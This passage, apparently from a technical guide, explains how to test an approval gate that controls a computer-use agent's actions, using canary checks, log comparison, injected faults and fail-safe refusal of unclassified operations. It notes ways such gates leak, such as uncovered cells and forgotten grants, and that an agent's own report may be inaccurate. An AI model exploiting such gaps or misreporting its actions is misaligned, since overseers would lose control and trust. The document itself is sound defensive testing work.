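The test consists of 78 runs, two for each of the 36 cells and one capture in each launch mode. At half a minute each, they take 39 minutes, and a script can do most of them.

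The fifth step may seem unnecessary, but a canary that stays unchanged proves little if the click could never have reached it. The driver may lack a permission or be looking at the wrong window. The tester has to compare the canary with the gate's log:

| Canary | Gate's log | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | "Deny", or "ask" without approval | The gate stopped the action |
| Changed | No decision | The gate doesn't cover this cell |
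| Changed | "Allow" | The gate ran, but a rule or forgotten grant let the action through |
| Unchanged | No decision | The test is inconclusive |

Testers should rely on the canary's state rather than the agent's report. Cua's tests of the driver follow a similar rule, though they check whether input works, not whether someone approved it. A test passes if the application's state changed as intended or the driver returned the exact refusal expected. It fails if the input appears to succeed but has no effect.

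A test should use the real software for everything except the model's answer. ConnectOnion's tests of another approval feature run a real agent with the real approval component, because a simplified substitute might skip the step that contains the defect. They also check that a single-use approval can't authorise a different tool or a later call. A tester can check this with the canary by approving one click and then proposing a second.

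The tests also need checking. Zhu and Wang deliberately introduced 24 faults into their list of routes, for example by removing a route or adding a path around the check, and their validation caught all of them. To confirm that the canary test measures the gate, a tester can switch the gate off for one launch mode and check that all six of that mode's cells fail.

Complete mediation also covers start-up and recovery, so a few cells should get extra runs: one with the policy file missing, one after a restart mid-task, and one after the user withdraws a grant.

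Even if every test passes, the result covers only the listed routes. Anderson made this point about "tiger teams", specialists who tested computers by trying to break into them. He argued that if they failed to get in, the security of the system was still unknown.

### Refusing new operations until someone classifies them

Suppose an update gives the agent in the table a seventh operation, a triple click, which expands the table to 42 cells. If the gate holds only listed operations for approval, the new one runs everywhere without approval and coverage falls from 33% to 29%. If the driver refuses any operation that no one has classified, all six new cells are covered and coverage rises to 43%.

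Saltzer and Schroeder called the second approach "fail-safe defaults" and recommended it because users quickly notice a mistaken refusal. The stricter policy for Inspect follows the same principle.

Cua's standard mode refuses unknown operations that it classifies as risky. It also treats "type_text_chars", an alternative name for typing, as "type_text", so a rule for one applies to both. Zhu and Wang's approach refuses every new route until someone has added it to the inventory and connected it to the check. Changing a route or its check also cancels outstanding approvals.

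A developer can apply the same rule by comparing the driver's list of operations with the coverage table at each start. The harness refuses any operation missing from the table and names it in an error message. Someone then decides whether the operation is read-only or mutating, without relying solely on the tool author's label. They run the canary tests in all six launch modes before allowing it.
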